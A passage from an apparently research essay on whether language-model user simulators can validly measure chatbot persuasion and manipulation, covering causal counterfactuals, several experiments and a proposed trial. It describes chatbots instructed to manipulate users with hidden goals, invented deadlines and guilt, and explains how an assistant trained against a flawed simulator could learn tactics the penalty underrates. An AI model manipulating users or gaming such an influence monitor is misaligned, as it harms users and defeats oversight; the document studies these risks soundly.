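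Other results are less encouraging. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to predict the choices of digital twins under both conditions of two experiments on default options, with 600 people in each. The resulting average effects were substantially biased, so at least some of the predicted individual effects were wrong. *Uncertainty-Guided LLM Semantic Augmentation for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) reports one comparison in which a language model alone scored 52 on a Qini-type measure, while four conventional methods scored between 219 and 351. Those methods learn from outcomes in the dataset, which gives them an advantage if the language model did not.

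*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models differ in how strongly demographic characteristics change the simulated effect. In April 2026, Laudy judged that no language-model simulator had passed his full series of tests for any specific causal question.

### Asking the same person twice

Another approach, the crossover design, uses each person as her own comparison. Every participant goes through both conditions in random order, and the researcher subtracts one response from the other. Holland names two assumptions this requires. Temporal stability means that a person's response to a condition doesn't depend on when she encounters it. Causal transience means that the first condition doesn't affect her response to the second. Both assumptions are reasonable for a light switch, and perhaps for the colour of a button on a web page.

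Causal transience often fails for beliefs, because an argument can keep influencing a person after she has read it. Suppose Ana would put the breakdown risk at 20 after neutral information and at 60 after the message. If she reads the neutral text first, she answers 20 and then 60, which gives the correct effect of 40. If she reads the message first, she answers 60 and may well answer 60 again after the neutral text, which gives an effect of 0. The average over the two orders is then 20, half the true effect. Using only the first answers removes this bias, but it also makes the study an ordinary randomized experiment.

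Comparing a person's answers before and after a single conversation doesn't reveal the conversation's effect on that person either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) calls this change an individual-level treatment effect, but that is accurate only if the person's answer would have stayed the same without the conversation. People can answer the same question differently when asked again, as the Twin-2K-500 retest showed, though their answers probably vary less within one sitting than over several weeks.

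Carry-over matters less when each message concerns a different topic. Ana could discuss 20 topics, and a coin toss could decide whether she gets a persuasive message or neutral information on each one. The difference in her average opinion change between the two conditions would estimate how persuadable she is in general. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) uses ten political topics per participant but keeps each participant in the same condition for all ten, so it can't compare one person's responses across conditions.

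Even twenty topics would give only a rough estimate of Ana's own effect. If her changes have a standard deviation of 20 points across topics, the standard error with ten topics per condition is 20 × √(2/10), or about 9 points. Reducing it to 1.5 points would take about 360 topics per condition. The design is more useful for testing a simulator across many people, because the researcher can check whether those predicted to be more persuadable actually changed more. But if true persuadability has a standard deviation of 5 points across people, even a perfect simulator's predictions would correlate with the 20-topic estimates at only about 0.49. The experiment would also estimate only Ana's average response, and she might be hard to persuade about politics but easy to rush at a checkout.

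### Would Ana have bought it anyway?

A regulator investigating a complaint already knows that Ana saw the pressure message and bought the warranty. Pearl's three steps show how to use those facts. Suppose, as a simple model, that customers arrive with inclinations to buy spread evenly between 0 and 100. They buy after neutral information if their inclination is above 50, and after the pressure message if it is above 40. This model produces the purchase rates of 50% and 60%.

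1. **Infer the hidden trait.** Ana bought after the message, so her inclination is somewhere between 40 and 100. Pearl calls this step abduction.
2. **Change the condition.** Replace the message with neutral information and leave her inclination as it is. In Tian and Pearl's terms, one deletes the equation that determines which text she sees and sets the text to a fixed value.
3. **Predict.** She would buy after neutral information if her inclination is above 50, which is true of five sixths of the range from 40 to 100.

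The model therefore gives a probability of 1/6, or 17%, that Ana would not have bought without the message. Tian and Pearl call this the probability of necessity:

PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | A = 1, Y = 1).

The answer from the three steps is only as accurate as the model. If the second column of the first table is right, 60 of 100 customers buy after the message and 40 of those 60 would not have bought without it, so the probability of necessity is 67%. But the experiment's results are consistent with any probability from 17% (10/60) to 83% (50/60).

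With a language model, a researcher could carry out these steps by generating many detailed profiles that fit Ana's record, showing each one the message, and rerunning those that buy the warranty with the neutral page instead. The method depends on the profiles containing whatever drives both decisions. With only a short persona, the purchase in the first run would have no effect on the second, and the probability of necessity would come out at 50% because the persona declines the warranty in half of all neutral runs.

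When a coin toss decides which message Ana sees, her purchase after seeing it gives information about her character, but the message alone does not. So changing the picture of Ana in the first step to account for her purchase is not user drift.

### Assumptions and records that narrow the answer

If the message never puts anyone off, only the first column of the first table is possible, and the probability of necessity is exactly 17%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. Under it, a randomized experiment gives

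PN = (P₁ − P₀)/P₁ = 1 − P₀/P₁.

Without monotonicity, the same formula gives the lower bound. Tian and Pearl apply this to a rule courts have often used, which assigns legal responsibility when an exposure more than doubles the risk of harm. If a message more than doubles the purchase rate, more than half of the people who bought after seeing it would not have bought without it, even if the message deterred others from buying.

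Monotonicity is doubtful for pressure tactics, since some customers leave when a shop rushes them. An experiment can refute it by finding a subgroup in which the message lowers purchases, as it did among the unhurried customers. The shop's ordinary records provide a second check, because if the message never puts anyone off, the purchase rate under any mixture of the two texts must lie between the rate when everyone sees neutral information and the rate when everyone sees the message. Passing either check doesn't prove the assumption.

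Ordinary records can also narrow the bounds without it. Suppose the shop's software normally chooses 50 of every 100 customers to see the message, and 40 of them buy. The other 50 see neutral information, and 30 of them buy. The experiment on the same population showed that 50 of 100 would buy if everyone saw neutral information. Thirty of those 50 buyers are already in the group that saw neutral information, so the other 20 must be people who saw the message but would have bought with neutral information too.

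So at most 20 of the 40 buyers would have bought anyway. At least 10 would have, because only 10 of the people who saw the message didn't buy. The message was therefore necessary for between 20 and 30 of the 40 purchases, which puts the probability of necessity for these customers between 50% and 75%. The total of 70 purchases is higher than either text would produce if everyone saw it. The software must be showing the message to customers who respond to pressure and not showing it to some who would be put off.

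### An impossible standard or a target

One reading of these results is that nobody can validate a simulator person by person. No one can ever observe both of a person's outcomes, so better models and larger experiments will not reveal how they are paired. Laudy notes that even a simulator that perfectly predicts what people did can generate arbitrarily wrong counterfactuals. On this view, auditors should stop making claims about individuals and report average and subgroup effects.

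Alternatively, researchers can treat the individual standard as a target and approach it by using finer subgroups and stating bounds. A regulator often doesn't need an exact probability. Suppose she asks whether a buyer would more likely than not have declined the warranty without the message. For all buyers in the experiment, the probability is between 17% and 83%, which doesn't answer her question. Purchase rates within subgroups narrow the range to between 71% and 100% for buyers who were in a hurry, so the answer for them is yes, and to between 0% and 40% for unhurried buyers, so the answer for them is no.

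This second reading is more useful, but its verdict is about a group. The range of 71% to 100% describes hurried customers who bought, including Ana. If she is also unusually distrustful of salespeople, the range for hurried, distrustful buyers might be quite different, and the shop may have too few of them to find out. When the regulator's threshold lies between the bounds, a simulator can still produce a single number for Ana, but experimental data give no reason to prefer it to any other number within the bounds.

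## Testing simulated belief change in conversations

In most of the examples so far, Ana reads one text and then answers. In a conversation she can object, and the chatbot chooses its next message based on her reply. A simulator that gets her first reply wrong will therefore receive a different second message than Ana would have, and its errors can build up. To test a simulator in conversations, researchers need to measure people's beliefs at several points in a conversation, and few studies have done so.

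### Belief reports after every message

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform for this purpose called PersuasionTrace. A participant rates from 0 to 100 how much she agrees with a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid". GPT-5 then argues the opposite side, usually for four turns. She rates the claim again after each of its messages and once more at the end. The instructions allowed GPT-5 to lie, so the data mix honest persuasion with manipulation.

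In one group, 84 people discussed the claim about social media, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into two clusters by how their beliefs changed over the conversation. The 44 people in one cluster ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on average, while the 40 in the other ended about 44 points closer, after a large early shift that partly reversed. Moore and colleagues had set the algorithm to find two clusters, so it would have produced two even if people varied smoothly between small and large changes. Still, a simulator that moved everyone by the overall average of 23 points would be about 20 points off for a typical member of either cluster.

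How a belief changes during a conversation can matter as much as the final belief. If Ana can click "buy" at any time, she might do so when her belief peaks after the second message, and her lower final rating would then not explain the purchase.

These paths do not show how much of the change GPT-5 caused. Only nine people were in the control condition, where they discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The researchers also recruited some groups at different times and filled them by quota, so differences between groups may partly reflect who joined them. Repeating the questions could also affect the answers, because someone who has just typed 30 may not want to type 60 a minute later.

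### A simulator with explicit beliefs

Moore and colleagues built a simulator that stores the simulated person's beliefs as probabilities in a Bayesian network, rather than only prompting a language model to play the participant. The network specifies how beliefs depend on one another. For example, a simulated person who believes that short videos reduce attention spans is more likely to believe the claim about social media.

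After each message, a language model splits the text into separate arguments and decides which beliefs each one concerns. It gives each argument a score p, from 0 to 1, for how strongly it supports the persuader's side, and rates its use of logic, emotion and credibility. For a supporting argument, the program multiplies the odds of the belief by

1 + f·u, where u = 2(p − 0.5).

Here f combines the argument's relevance with its rhetorical force for this simulated person, who may respond to logic, emotion or credibility. If p is 0.9 and f is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 1.4, which raises a belief from 50% to 58%. The network adjusts the related beliefs, and a language model writes the person's reply.

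The researchers compared this simulator with an ordinary prompted model and with a prompted model that could read the network's structure but did not use the update rule.

| Measure | Bayesian network | Prompted model | Prompted model with network structure | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, rated by GPT-5.4 (0 to 100) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Error in reproducing human beliefs (0 to 1) | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
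| Gap between arguing for and against a claim | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | |
| Extra movement from bare assertion | −0.069 | 0.076 | 0.098 | |

The simulator's largest advantage is in human-likeness, but that is the weakest evidence about belief change. GPT-5.4 read conversations with their belief ratings and judged how human they seemed. The simulator scored slightly higher than real people, so the score cannot be measuring distance from human behaviour.

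The second row is a more direct test. The researchers started each simulator with a person's initial beliefs and compared its results with those of people who had started in the same range. The figure for people is the error from predicting each person's result from other participants in that range. The three simulators hardly differ, and Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal. Adding a prediction of no change to this comparison would be useful, since about half of the participants' beliefs barely changed.

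For the third row, the persuader argued for a claim in one conversation and against it in another, with the simulator starting equally far from the persuader's position each time. One prompted simulator moved 92 points towards letting felons vote but did not move at all in the other direction. Moore and colleagues treat a smaller gap between the two directions as better, but people can be easier to move in one direction too. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 616 people in Britain to spoken conversations with GPT-4o about feminism or to a control task. GPT-4o changed opinions more when it maintained that feminism had not gone far enough than when it maintained the opposite, a difference that a perfectly symmetrical simulator would not reproduce.

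The last row compares GPT-5 with a persuader that only repeats that the claim is true or false. In one conversation about internet censorship, the bare assertion moved a prompted simulator by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one point. Such messages have less effect on the Bayesian network, partly by design, because its update rule should give little weight to an assertion without logic, emotion or credibility. Nobody tried the bare assertion on people, but they seem unlikely to find it more persuasive than an argument.

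The choice of simulator also changed which persuader looked most effective. The researchers ranked five recent language models and the bare assertion. The bare assertion came last with the Bayesian network, second with the prompted simulator, and first with the simulator that could read the network. An auditor using a prompted simulator to find the most manipulative chatbot could flag the wrong one.

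### Single replies on Reddit

A simpler test is whether one reply changes someone's mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The poster marks a reply with a delta symbol if it changes her view. The researchers assembled 3,016 pairs, each with a successful and an unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight language models played the poster, read one reply at a time and decided whether it had changed their view.

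The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the model and the poster agree, and p_e is the share expected if the model's decisions were unrelated to the poster's. Because half of the replies had succeeded, p_e is 0.5 however often a model answers yes, and the formula reduces to κ = 2p_o − 1. GPT-5.5 had the highest kappa, 0.178, so it agreed with posters 59% of the time. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest, 0.079, and agreed 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

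With equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful replies, kappa equals the difference between a model's persuasion rates for the two kinds. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the unsuccessful ones, while GLM-4.7 accepted 38% and 27%. Gemini's simulated poster is much easier to persuade than GLM's, but both barely distinguish successful replies from unsuccessful ones.

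The prompt affected the results as much as the choice of model did. Chen and colleagues also asked the models to predict, as outside observers, whether the reply had persuaded the poster. All eight models gave lower persuasion rates as observers than when playing the poster. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 80% to 20%. A researcher could therefore make the same people look highly susceptible or highly resistant by rewording the instructions.

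The models and the posters also responded to different features of a reply. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of posters but 24% of simulated posters, averaged across models. Replies that combined emotion with appeals to credibility, such as personal experience or expertise, persuaded 43% of posters and 49% of simulated ones. Replies that also used logic persuaded 57% and 66%. People were more open to replies that introduced new material, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the post. If a simulator responds too weakly to emotion, an auditor could underestimate a chatbot that persuades through fear or guilt. However, about 60 replies, or 1% of the sample, were purely emotional, so the size of the gap for those replies is uncertain.

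These data are observational. Commenters chose which posts to answer and how to argue, and emotional appeals may be more common on subjects where people are harder to persuade. The persuasion rates therefore do not measure the effects of different kinds of appeal. Comparing replies to the same post removes some differences between posters, but a successful reply may have come from a better writer. A delta is the poster's judgement that a reply changed her mind, and no record shows what she would have believed without it. Chen and colleagues also note that a reply counts as unsuccessful if it succeeded only after further discussion.

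The models also had no information about the poster beyond the post. People with the same information might not do much better, so their guesses about the same replies would be a fairer benchmark than perfect agreement.

### What a simulator would have to reproduce

Randomized experiments with manipulative chatbots provide a better benchmark. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement in one of three conditions. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive or invent information. The rest read arguments on flip cards instead of talking to a model.

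The flip cards also favoured one side, so the experiment measures what a conversation adds to one-sided text. It can't show how the conversation or the cards compare with neutral information. Researchers who test a simulator against this experiment must give it the same cards in the baseline condition.

Participants rated their position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They then faced choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as giving up part of a bonus to support a campaign, invest in a fund or try a supplement. The researchers counted how many people's beliefs crossed the midpoint or became stronger in the intended direction, and reported the results as odds ratios. A simulator should match the underlying percentages, because an odds ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 10% to 18% or from 50% to 67%. It should also match the changes in points, since moving from 49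 to 51 crosses the midpoint but moving from 5 to 45 does not.

The simulator would also have to reproduce a pattern that differed by subject:

- On public policy, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the flip cards, with no significant difference between the two versions.
- On investments, both versions again beat the cards, and the version with manipulative instructions strengthened more beliefs than the other.
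- On supplements, the version without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

Participants found the model more repetitive and less engaging when it discussed supplements, which might explain the last result. A simulated user who reads every message with the same patience would probably miss this effect. Participants in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States on most measures, so passing a test on American data alone would not show that a simulator is accurate elsewhere.

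The other experiment, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, compared manipulative GPT-4o agents with a neutral one. Its 233 participants decided what they would do about hypothetical problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four, talked to an agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The neutral agent tried to benefit the user. A manipulative agent secretly promoted one of the harmful options, and an enhanced version also had a list of established psychological tactics. The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option or to the good one.

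| Agent | Financial: harmful | Financial: best | Emotional: harmful | Emotional: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

A simulator would have to show harmful switches rising by about 33 percentage points for financial decisions and 30 for emotional ones, with almost no additional effect from the list of tactics. It would also have to show harmful switches in the neutral condition, where more than a quarter of financial decisions changed for the worse.

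The paper's abstract gives different financial rates, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one. The table's figures are probably correct, since they fit the reported effect size. Under Tian and Pearl's lower bound, the table's rates imply that at least 54% of the harmful switches would not have happened with the neutral agent. The abstract's rates lower this bound to 43%, which is too low to show that manipulation was more likely than not the cause. With only about 40 people per agent in each domain, sampling error could also move the bound across 50%.

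Most participants called the manipulative agents helpful. In the financial problems, 13% of those who talked to the basic manipulative agent and 29% of those who talked to the enhanced one mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. A simulated user that recognizes the ulterior motive more often than people do could resist the manipulation for reasons that wouldn't apply to real users.

### More tactics do not mean more influence

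In the public policy conversations in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a language model judge identified manipulative tactics in 30.3% of responses when the model was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Participants' beliefs did not change significantly more often when the model had this instruction. A simulator whose users changed their beliefs a little more with each tactic would predict a difference that the experiment did not detect.

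Across individual conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging other people and sowing doubt about the user's surroundings were associated with more. These correlations are exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests. The researchers did not randomly assign the tactics within each condition, so the correlations could reflect confounding, for instance if the model appealed to fear mainly when a participant resisted.

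The researchers found higher rates of manipulative tactics in synthetic conversations than in real ones, and think simulated participants probably interact with the chatbot differently from real people. A simulated user can therefore distort an audit both by reacting wrongly to a manipulative message and by causing the chatbot to send messages that a person would not have received.

### Simulated victims

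Some studies draw conclusions about susceptibility without any human data. In the hackathon project *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) had language models play users who asked for advice on eight decisions, from what to eat for lunch to whether to report misconduct at work. They instructed some assistants to steer users towards choices that contradicted the users' goals, and some of these assistants planned their approach first.

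| Malicious assistant | Advice accepted after one recommendation | Advice accepted after one further exchange |
|---|---|---|
| With a plan | 14.7% | 35.8% |
| Without a plan | 2.1% | 5.6% |

Pi and colleagues' longer conversations contained only one additional exchange, and the users were models. From these conversations, they conclude that users become increasingly vulnerable as interactions get deeper, and they warn of significant risks from extended engagement. But a model may concede after a second recommendation because its training makes it agreeable, as Moore's prompted simulators did in response to bare assertions. Attributing the rise to manipulation would also require knowing how much an additional exchange raises acceptance of good advice.

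The limited human evidence doesn't show steadily growing vulnerability either. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, the cluster of participants who changed their minds substantially did so mostly early on, and some of the change later reversed. The experiment involved different topics and a different persuader, so it doesn't refute the claim about malicious assistants, but it is a reason to test that claim on people.

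The simulated conversations are better evidence about the assistants. Pi and colleagues knew which ones had malicious instructions, so they could measure how many a detector missed. A detector that gave yes-or-no answers missed 73% on average, and one that scored manipulation from 0 to 10 missed 20%. Neither figure depends on whether a person would have followed the advice. The detectors might perform differently on real conversations, especially if manipulative tactics are rarer in them.

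Pi and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users don't fully capture human decisions and emotions, and say they used simulation to avoid exposing people to harmful manipulation. That is a reason not to run a dangerous experiment, but evidence about people is still missing. The 233-person trial reduced the risk to participants by using hypothetical choices, excluding people with reported health conditions and explaining the deception afterwards.

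### A trial for conversational simulators

A trial designed to validate a simulator could combine the strengths of these experiments. It could use a low-stakes decision, such as whether to buy a warranty with a small bonus, and proceed as follows:

1. **Before the conversation.** Each participant provides background information and rates her beliefs and options.
2. **Registration.** The researchers fix the simulator's version, prompts and number of runs. They register its predictions for every participant in every arm, using only the information from the first step.
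3. **Random assignment.** A random draw sends each participant to a neutral conversation about the decision, an honest attempt to persuade her, a manipulative attempt to persuade her, or a conversation about an unrelated topic.
4. **Measurement.** Participants repeat their ratings after every message, at the end, and three weeks later. They also make the actual decision. A randomly chosen half skip the ratings during the conversation, which reveals whether the questions alter the outcome.

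The honest and manipulative chatbots should promote the same option for the same length of time. The honest one would disclose its goal and use only true, relevant arguments, while the manipulative one could invent a deadline or exploit guilt. The difference between these arms would estimate the effect of using manipulative means instead of honest ones. Without the honest arm, a simulator that responds to persuasion in general could appear to respond to manipulation in particular. Suppose belief in the need for a warranty rises by 4 points after a neutral conversation, 10 after honest persuasion and 16 after manipulation. A simulator that predicts 4, 16 and 16 correctly predicts the 12-point difference between manipulation and neutral conversation, but it predicts no difference between manipulation and honest persuasion, where the actual difference is 6 points.

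The neutral conversation may still influence answers, so it can't replace a no-influence condition. In the experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, GPT-4o shifted opinions in a pro-feminist direction even without an assigned position. They could detect this because participants in the control group recorded their views without talking to the model. In the proposed trial, the unrelated conversation would serve a similar purpose by showing how answers change when nobody discusses the decision.

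The main score would be the error in the difference between two arms, a and b, at each time t:

[S_t(a) − S_t(b)] − [H_t(a) − H_t(b)],

where S is the mean simulated belief and H is the mean human belief. The researchers would report this in points for each pair of arms, with its uncertainty, alongside a baseline that predicts no difference. They could calculate the same score for purchases. The registered predictions would also allow them to sort participants by predicted effect and check whether the observed effects follow the same order, and questions about settled facts could reveal user drift.

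For these predictions, the simulator should hold its own conversations with the same chatbots. The researchers should then compare how often each manipulative tactic appears in the simulated and human conversations. If the rates differ, the simulator has changed the treatment as well as the response. To separate the two problems, they could later give the simulator the messages that real participants received and have it report a belief after each one. This replay can't replace the registered test, because the transcript also includes the participant's replies, which may reveal what she believes.

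To learn which tactics work, the researchers should assign them at random within the manipulative arm. One participant might face a false deadline and another an appeal to guilt, regardless of how much either resists. A simulator could then be scored on how well it reproduces the difference between the two tactics' effects, without the confounding in the DeepMind correlations.

If changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 250 people per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between honest persuasion and manipulation. Comparing four tactics with the same precision would take about 250 people per tactic, or 1,000 in the manipulative arm alone. If a quarter of participants don't return after three weeks, each group would need to start with about 335. The researchers would also need to check whether dropout differs between arms, since people who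 regret a rushed purchase might be less willing to come back.

The delayed measurement tests whether the influence lasts, which none of these human experiments measured. People forget arguments, talk to friends and reconsider, but a language model asked to imagine three weeks passing still has the whole conversation in its prompt. If it repeats its final rating, its answer amounts to a prediction that the influence lasts in full. The trial would show whether that prediction holds equally for honest and manipulative persuasion.

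## How accurate a simulator must be to support a finding of manipulation

A trial like this would show how large a simulator's errors are, but whether they are small enough depends on what someone does with the predictions. A company might rank two assistants by how strongly they influence people, or pick out conversations for its staff to read. A developer might penalize influence while training an assistant, and a regulator might want to establish that a shop manipulated Ana. Each use requires the simulator to predict a different effect accurately.

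### Ranking two assistants

To rank two assistants, a simulator only has to get the sign of the difference between their average effects right. Suppose one assistant raises people's belief that they need a warranty by 4 points, and a second, which relies on guilt, raises it by 7. A simulator that doubles both effects still ranks them correctly, but one that responds to guilt half as strongly as people do, and is otherwise accurate, predicts 3.5 points for the second assistant and ranks it below the first.

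Someone who only needs a ranking can therefore object that validating a simulator person by person is too strict, and there is evidence for this view. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a review of over 100 simulation studies, which found that simulations often get the direction of an effect right but are far less reliable about its size. It also cites a test on the Upworthy headlines in which a panel of ten simulated personas ranked headlines worse than a single prompt describing a generic reader. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people built things such as web apps and games with an AI agent. The simulator that best recovered the agents' ranking was not the one that best preserved individual users' goals, constraints and manner.

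The objection is right about rankings, but a ranking still needs its own test. Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged a simulator in ten ways and tested whether existing evaluation methods detected the damage. In one case, they instructed the simulated users to favour one agent by excusing its errors and accepting imperfect work. This changed the agents' ranks, but none of three earlier sets of metrics detected it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) provided a fourth method. It compared 31 simulators with 451 people and gave the best simulator 76.0 points on an index where people scored 92.7. Its method separated the biased simulations from the unaltered ones little better than chance. Zhou and colleagues' own check detected the bias because it compared the simulated ranking with one based on real users' reactions.

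A correct ranking also has no zero point. If both assistants manipulate people, one of them will still come out as the less influential.

### Screening a thousand conversations

A company that screens conversations for human review needs the simulator to predict large effects more often in manipulative conversations than in others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations are manipulative, and a simulator-based test catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

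| | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The test flags 135 conversations, of which 40, or about 30%, are manipulative. That is useful for screening, because staff who read 135 conversations chosen at random would find only about 7 manipulative ones. Staff who rely on the test would read 95 conversations that aren't manipulative and miss 10 that are. But a regulator who treated each flag as a finding of manipulation would be wrong about 70% of the time.

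If p is the share of conversations that are manipulative, s the share of these that the test catches, and f the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Catching every manipulative conversation would raise this share only from 30% to 34%. Cutting the false-flag rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 81%. The share also depends heavily on p. On a benchmark where half of the conversations are manipulative, 89% of the same test's flags would be correct. If 5 in 1,000 real conversations were manipulative, about 4% of its flags would be correct.

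A second simulator could help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 32 of the 40 correct flags and about 10 of the 95 false ones, so 77% of the conversations flagged by both would be manipulative. If both simulators made the same mistakes, the share would stay at 30%. Some overlap is likely. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains simulators for use in training assistants, warns that simulators from different model families may share biases.

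The rates of 80% and 10% are also hard to measure. If "manipulative" means that the conversation changed the user's decision, nobody can label the test conversations. Researchers could instead use conversations in which they had instructed the assistant to manipulate. That would measure how well the test recognizes attempts rather than effects, which differ because people's beliefs sometimes change no more when the assistant has such instructions than when it doesn't. Sorting people by predicted effect in a randomized experiment can't label individual conversations either.

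### A finding about one person

To find that the shop manipulated Ana, a regulator needs the answer to the counterfactual question about her and evidence about the shop's methods. In a ranking, an error about one customer might average out over the others, but in a finding about Ana alone it doesn't.

That other evidence affects how likely a flagged conversation is to be manipulative. In the example, a flag is eight times as likely in a manipulative conversation as in another one (80% against 10%). Before the test, the odds that a conversation is manipulative are 1 to 19. A flag raises them to 8 to 19, which is the 30% probability calculated above. Suppose instead that the transcript shows an invented deadline, and that half of all conversations with invented deadlines change the customer's decision. The odds then start at 1 to 1, and a flag raises them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

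This calculation assumes that the simulator makes false flags as often in conversations with invented deadlines as in others. The rate may be higher with deadlines, because a language model can recognize a deadline as a pressure tactic and overstate its effect. If the simulator flagged 60% of the conversations in which a deadline changed nothing, the odds would rise only to 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. A flag would then mostly indicate that a deadline was present, which was already known. A regulator therefore needs to know the false-flag rate for the specific tactic in the case. Even then, the 89% describes conversations like Ana's as a group rather than hers in particular.

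### Would she endorse the decision on reflection?

Some critics would call the causal standard too weak, because even a correct effect does not show what Ana would endorse after thinking about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a tension between what users want in the moment, such as more engagement, and what they say they want on reflection, such as a more fulfilling life. Current simulator tests don't cover this tension. *MIMESIS* acknowledges that its metrics do not assess effects on users' autonomy, trust or long-term welfare. Researchers can gather some evidence of what users would endorse through disclosure, debriefing and delayed measurement, though each method has weaknesses.

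Researchers could test the effect of disclosure by telling a random half of participants beforehand that the chatbot earns a commission on every warranty. If the message then has no effect on them, its influence probably depended on concealing the commission. An effect that remains doesn't show that the influence was legitimate. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, labelling content as AI-generated has not proven effective at reducing manipulation, and people who know a lot about AI are just as likely to be deceived. Such a label reveals less than a statement about commissions, but people may disregard both. Disclosure can also make people distrust honest advice, so a smaller effect isn't proof of manipulation.

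After the experiment, the researchers could debrief the buyers by revealing any false claims and offering everyone a refund. Suppose 50 of 100 people buy after neutral information and 60 of 100 buy after the pressure message. After the debriefing, 5 buyers in the neutral group and 15 in the pressure group cancel, leaving 45 in each. The message's effect on the number of purchases has disappeared, which suggests that people did not endorse its influence on them. The neutral group is needed because some people cancel whatever they have seen. But the result doesn't identify who bought because of the message. A customer who wanted the warranty anyway might cancel it because she is angry with the shop, while one who bought it because of the message might keep it because she doesn't like to admit a mistake.

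**Delayed measurement.** Asking people weeks later whether they would make the same choice again gives them time to reflect, but also time to forget or get used to the purchase. The washing machine might also break down in the meantime, which would make even a pressured decision look wise. Comparing groups that received different messages helps account for these ordinary changes, but not if the influence itself produced the later approval, as it might for Ana's conspiracy videos.

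If people reject a choice after disclosure, after debriefing and again weeks later, that is fairly good evidence that they don't endorse it. A simulator that predicts purchases well could still be wrong about all three responses, so anyone who uses it to judge endorsement has to validate it on those responses too.

### Validating on mild cases

Researchers can run such experiments about warranties, but they can't randomly assign people to chatbots that encourage drug use or persuade them to give up their savings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated conversations about subjects including substance abuse and theft, and cited cost and possible ethical problems as reasons for not testing real users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Hullman and colleagues describe a proposal to use simulated participants where human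 data are difficult or impossible to obtain, such as in riskier versions of the Stanford Prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. This would be heuristic validation, because there would be no human results from the risky setting to compare with the simulation.

The simulator is tested least on the most harmful kinds of pressure. Suppose researchers try three mild levels of pressure on people, numbered 1 to 3, which raise purchases by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points, and the simulator predicts all three effects exactly. At level 10, it predicts an increase of 20 points. People might recognize the pressure and respond no more than they did at level 3, or they might give in suddenly, raising purchases by 50 points. The mild experiments are consistent with all of these outcomes. Severe cases can also involve people unlike those tested, because researchers often exclude participants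 who seem vulnerable.

Several methods can reduce the gap. Participants can face real consequences if the stakes are small, as in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Researchers can also test extrapolation by giving the simulator human results for levels 1 and 2 only and checking its prediction for level 3. If a shop already uses false deadlines, a regulator could make it remove them for a randomly chosen half of its customers. This would measure the effect on real purchases without exposing anyone to more pressure than before. However, the regulator would have to justify leaving the deadlines in place for the other half, and the method can't test tactics that nobody uses yet.

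### Why optimization breaks a validated simulator

Training can also take an assistant's messages outside the range on which researchers validated the simulator, and it does so systematically. Suppose a developer wants an assistant that is useful without influencing people unduly. She could reward it for

usefulness − λ × predicted influence,

where the simulator predicts the influence and λ sets the size of the penalty. A simulator that halves every effect does no harm here, because she can double λ. This is one reason why Carroll and Dragan's penalty could still favour the right recommender when their learned model misjudged the sizes of preference shifts. Errors that vary between messages are more serious. If the simulator underestimates guilt, the assistant can learn to use guilt, since it gets the benefit without the full penalty. If the simulator overestimates the influence of honest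 facts, the assistant can learn to withhold them. The effects must therefore be right, relative to one another, for every kind of message that training might produce.

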